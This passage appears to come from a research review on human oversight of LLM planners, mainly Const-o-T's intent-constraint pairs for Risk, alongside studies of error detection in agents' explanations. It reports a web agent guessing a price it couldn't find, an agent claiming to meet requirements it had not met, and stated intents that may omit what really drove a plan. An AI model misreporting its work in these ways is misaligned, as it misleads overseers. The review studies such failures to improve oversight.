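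The hint experiments would be easy to adapt to Const-o-T, whose prompt for Risk contains a sample pair that reinforces Green_C to protect a border. A researcher could change the territory in the sample and run the same strategies again. If troops moved towards whichever territory was in the sample, while the stated intents still referred to secure borders and routes of attack, the intents would be omitting the sample's influence.

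## Do people understand and correct these plans better?

In the Const-o-T user study, players preferred a planner that followed their strategy over planners that didn't. The study did not test whether reading intent-constraint pairs helped anyone understand a plan or fix it. Experiments with other kinds of displayed reasoning suggest that short, structured steps can make mistakes easier to find, but also that a tidy explanation can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

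### Three planners for 18 players

Alrashedy and colleagues had 18 people, with an average age of 21.7, play Risk against two simple computer opponents. Players described a strategy in a chat window, and the planner proposed moves that they could accept or ask to have changed. These games continued past the opening placement, where the main Risk tests stop, into turns of reinforcing, attacking and moving troops.

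Each player used the planner in three modes. In the aligned mode, it followed the player's strategy. In the agnostic mode, it ignored the strategy and played only to win. In the adversarial mode, it deliberately worked against the strategy. Players rated each mode on 7-point scales, and the aligned mode scored highest on all four measures:

| Measure | Overall test | Aligned vs agnostic (*d*) | Aligned vs adversarial (*d*) |
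|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | F(2,51) = 7.78, p < 0.01 | 1.29 | 0.90 |
| Usability | F(2,51) = 10.23, p < 0.001 | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| Trust | H(2) = 19.80, p < 0.001 | 1.76 | 1.51 |
| Alignment | H(2) = 23.75, p < 0.001 | 2.19 | 1.67 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. All eight differences in the table are statistically significant. The aligned planner scored 1.21 points above the agnostic planner and 0.84 above the adversarial planner on transparency. On usability, it scored 1.83 points above the agnostic planner and 1.07 above the adversarial one.

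Players rated the adversarial planner slightly higher than the agnostic one on every measure, including alignment (*d* = 0.43). None of these differences was significant, so they may be due to chance. Even so, one might have expected the planner working against the players to get their lowest alignment rating.

### Obedience and readability

Alrashedy and colleagues conclude that the intent-constraint representation improves transparency, trust and alignment. But the three modes differ in whether the planner does what the player asks. If players saw the intent-constraint pairs in every mode, the pairs can't explain why one mode scored higher. If they saw them only in the aligned mode, the study changed both what players saw and whether the planner followed their requests. No mode showed ordinary chain-of-thought text or the moves alone, so a planner that followed requests without showing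 reasons might have earned the same ratings.

Some of the questions also measure how well the planner follows players' strategies. One usability question was whether players could easily predict how rewording their strategy would change the planner's decisions. If the planner ignores the strategy, players have good reason to answer no, even if the display is clear.

A high transparency rating doesn't show that a player understood the plan. The researchers didn't ask players to predict a move, explain a placement or find a mistake. They also didn't report how often players asked for changes, or whether the revised plans suited the players better.

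Alrashedy and colleagues analyze the 54 ratings on each measure as if they came from 54 different people, but each player gave three of them, so the published p-values don't fit the design. A repeated-measures test would compare each player's ratings with one another. That would probably strengthen the result by removing the effect of some players giving higher ratings to everything. The paper also doesn't report the order in which players used the modes, and a player who started with the obedient planner might have judged the others more harshly.

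### Hard rules and soft preferences

In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that lets users write their own constraints. Users mark each constraint as hard, meaning the plan must never break it, or soft, meaning it is a preference. For a family trip to Venice, a hard constraint might be that the children wear flotation devices in the water, and a soft one might be a relaxed pace.

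In U-Define, a language model translates each hard rule into linear temporal logic and then back into English, so the user can confirm or delete it. Another model writes three candidate plans and converts them into a formal description. A model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations, then lists the hard rules each plan breaks. For soft preferences, a language-model judge gives each plan one to five stars and a written explanation. U-Define checks finished plans, whereas Const-o-T uses the constraints to filter actions during a search.

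Lee and colleagues compared the translations of 36 hard rules with versions they had written themselves and found an average similarity of 83.12%. For the formal descriptions of three plans, the similarity was 97.4%. These percentages are based on the number of character edits needed to turn one version into the other, so they are not rates of correct translation. For example, G means "always" in temporal logic and F means "eventually". Replacing G(*snack_given*) with F(*snack_given*) greatly changes the meaning, but the two formulas are still 93% similar because only one of 14 characters differs.

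The translator made no mistakes of that kind. It did weaken a rule from "the cook must get a snack while cooking" to "someone must get a snack at some point". It also used the wrong name for an event in 13 instances, and a checker can't match a rule to a plan if the same event has different names in each.

In the first user study, 12 people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party with four versions of the system. They rated the full system higher than a version without separate constraints for performance (p = 0.0037), usefulness (p = 0.0003) and satisfaction (p = 0.0052), and they needed fewer rounds of fixing constraints with it (p < 0.0001). They also rated the full system as more useful and satisfying than a version with only hard rules. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of a version with only soft preferences, so the study doesn't show that adding formal checks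 made people more satisfied. With 12 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The hard-only version needed fewer rounds of fixing than the full system, but this isn't clearly an improvement, since participants said it was partly because they had to wait about three minutes for each check. Participants also said that the hard-rule checks saved them from inspecting plans themselves, which helps only if the checks are right. Six participants were frustrated when the system misread a rule or missed a violation, and one called its repeated failure to check a rule "a deal breaker". Lee and colleagues measured how good people thought the plans were, but didn't count how many constraints the final plans satisfied.

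The second study involved six professionals, including a construction superintendent and an accountant. They relied mostly on hard rules and liked the list of broken rules because it showed them what to fix. One described the judge's comments on soft preferences as "uninvited opinions". Many of their rules, such as a $3,500 budget limit, didn't fit temporal logic, and the checks failed more often than in the first study.

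The professionals also struggled to remember and type in every rule. Const-o-T has the model write the constraints instead, but the user then has to notice what the model left out.

### Catching an agent's mistakes

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured whether people caught errors. They ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent's interface showed its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

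One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent guessed a youth price it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed. The guess was in the record, but participants found the record long and repetitive.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a cited text summary and 65% with a "specification". The specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, which makes it the closest of the three to a list of constraints. It also took the longest to review, averaging 525 seconds, compared with about 390 for the others. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some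 of the difference.

People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A plausible intent, such as "Hold Yellow as a base for reaching the rest of the board", could likewise keep people from noticing a bad constraint.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the agent's interface, with a tick, question mark or cross beside each requirement. Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77.1%) with this interface, compared with 35 (72.9%) with the original. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

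People caught errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer also rose, from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7. Each of those averages comes from only 11 judgements, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

The ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. In Risk, a tick beside "Place 14 troops on Yellow_D" would be accurate, but a player could still take it to mean that the placement suited their strategy.

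A list of assumptions would address this problem more directly. Participants praised that part of the specification, and in the second study two used it to find errors. For the Yellow player, the list might include "You didn't say how many territories to occupy. The planner chose one."

### Trust in flawed explanations

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often people notice flaws in an explanation. They showed each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario and a model's explanation of its moral judgement. They had planted an error in most of the explanations.

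| Explanation | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People's trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82). Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but had almost no effect on their trust ratings, so those ratings would not have shown that they were checking less carefully.

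Moral judgements are hard to verify, and people may do better with a map and a list of troops. But the low figure for missing steps is a concern for intent-constraint pairs, because Const-o-T drops any pair that fails its format tests, and the remaining pairs can look complete without the dropped one.

Readers are also poor at telling which parts of a model's reasoning affected later parts. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed individual sentences from a model's reasoning and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They asked 80 people with university degrees to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. People chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Someone who reads an intent followed by a constraint probably can't tell by reading whether the first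 led to the second, though they will naturally assume it did.

### The case for short steps

A player can read "Place 7 troops on Red_B" in a few seconds and change the 7 to a 5. With a page of reasoning, the player would find it much harder to tell which sentence to change and whether the planner would follow the change. In Const-o-T, a program enforces the edited constraint, at least when the planner doesn't use its fallback.

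Several user studies support keeping the steps short. In *When the Chain Breaks*, a 2026 study of how people diagnose reasoning errors, participants found long chains of thought repetitive and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that displayed reasoning helps people oversee an agent only when they can keep up with it. Full review is also uncommon, according to interviews cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. The 17 developers interviewed said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb.

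*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers often revise a plan with an agent before it starts work. Const-o-T's pairs could allow this kind of early revision because the model writes them all before the search begins.

The best experimental support comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 125 students checked solutions to arithmetic word problems, most with a planted error. Students who read ordinary text found the faulty step 66.1% of the time. The rate was 79.3% for those who saw the same reasoning as separate highlighted steps, 80.1% for lines of pseudo-code and 85.2% for a diagram. The pseudo-code is very similar to Const-o-T's arithmetic constraints, such as "white_bolts = blue_bolts / 2".

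Overall accuracy also rose, from 73.5% with ordinary text to between 80.6% and 85.6% with the other formats. That figure is less informative because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90% on telling right solutions from wrong ones. Rejecting everything would help less with finding the faulty step. The new formats also added colour coding and a problem summary, so the structure of the steps may not explain the whole improvement.

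*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers showed 50 people examples of reasoning in six formats and planted errors in some of them. With a plain chain of thought, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of correct examples. These figures were 57.1% and 19.2% with a format that wrote a plan first and then carried it out.

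The plan-first format still got the most votes, 26% compared with 22% for plain chain of thought. People's preferences were therefore a poor guide to which format helped them find errors, which is another reason not to treat Const-o-T's transparency ratings as a measure of understanding.

Lim and colleagues' percentages are based on few judgements, and the formats differed in wording as well as structure. Their examples were also short, averaging about four steps, so a plan had little to organise. Pairs may be more useful for longer plans, but neither experiment tested that.

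### A study with planted mismatches

A direct test would keep the planner the same and change only what people see. Each participant would write a Risk strategy and place their own troops, as a record of what they wanted. They would then review proposed plans in one of three displays: the placements alone, the placements with intent-constraint pairs, or the placements with an ordinary chain of thought.

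The researchers would plant faults in some of the plans:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The constraint doesn't match the intent | "Hold Red as a secure base", with 7 troops on Green_A |
| The intent gives a false reason | "Hold Red_C to block an attack from Yellow", with 7 troops on Red_C |
| Part of the strategy is missing | The player named three continents, but the plan covers two |

The first and third faults produce a bad placement, which people could catch in any display. The comparison would show whether the pairs help people notice the bad placement or make them think nothing is wrong. The second fault leaves a good placement with a bad reason, so it would test whether people check the reason at all.

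The study would also need plans without faults, because otherwise people could catch every error by rejecting every plan. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a suitable mixture, in which 7 of 18 actions overstepped the user's request. People might reject 70% of faulty plans and 40% of good ones with one display, but 60% and 10% with another. They would be better at telling good plans from bad with the second display, although they would catch fewer faults.

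The researchers could measure understanding by asking questions with definite answers, such as whether a constraint would allow 6 troops on Red_C. *STL* (2023) did this with formal rules, asking people whether every plan that satisfied a specification would win a game of capture the flag.

Participants would then correct the plans they rejected. The earth mover's distance between the corrected plan and the participant's own placement would show whether the correction had worked. Some participants could edit only the intents and others only the constraints, to test whether editing intents gives people real control over the plan.

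Eighteen participants would be too few. If a display raised the share of faults people caught from 50% to 70%, a study in which each person judged one faulty plan would need roughly 90 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some participants should also review strategies that other people wrote, since a supervisor who didn't write the strategy can compare the plan only with the written request.
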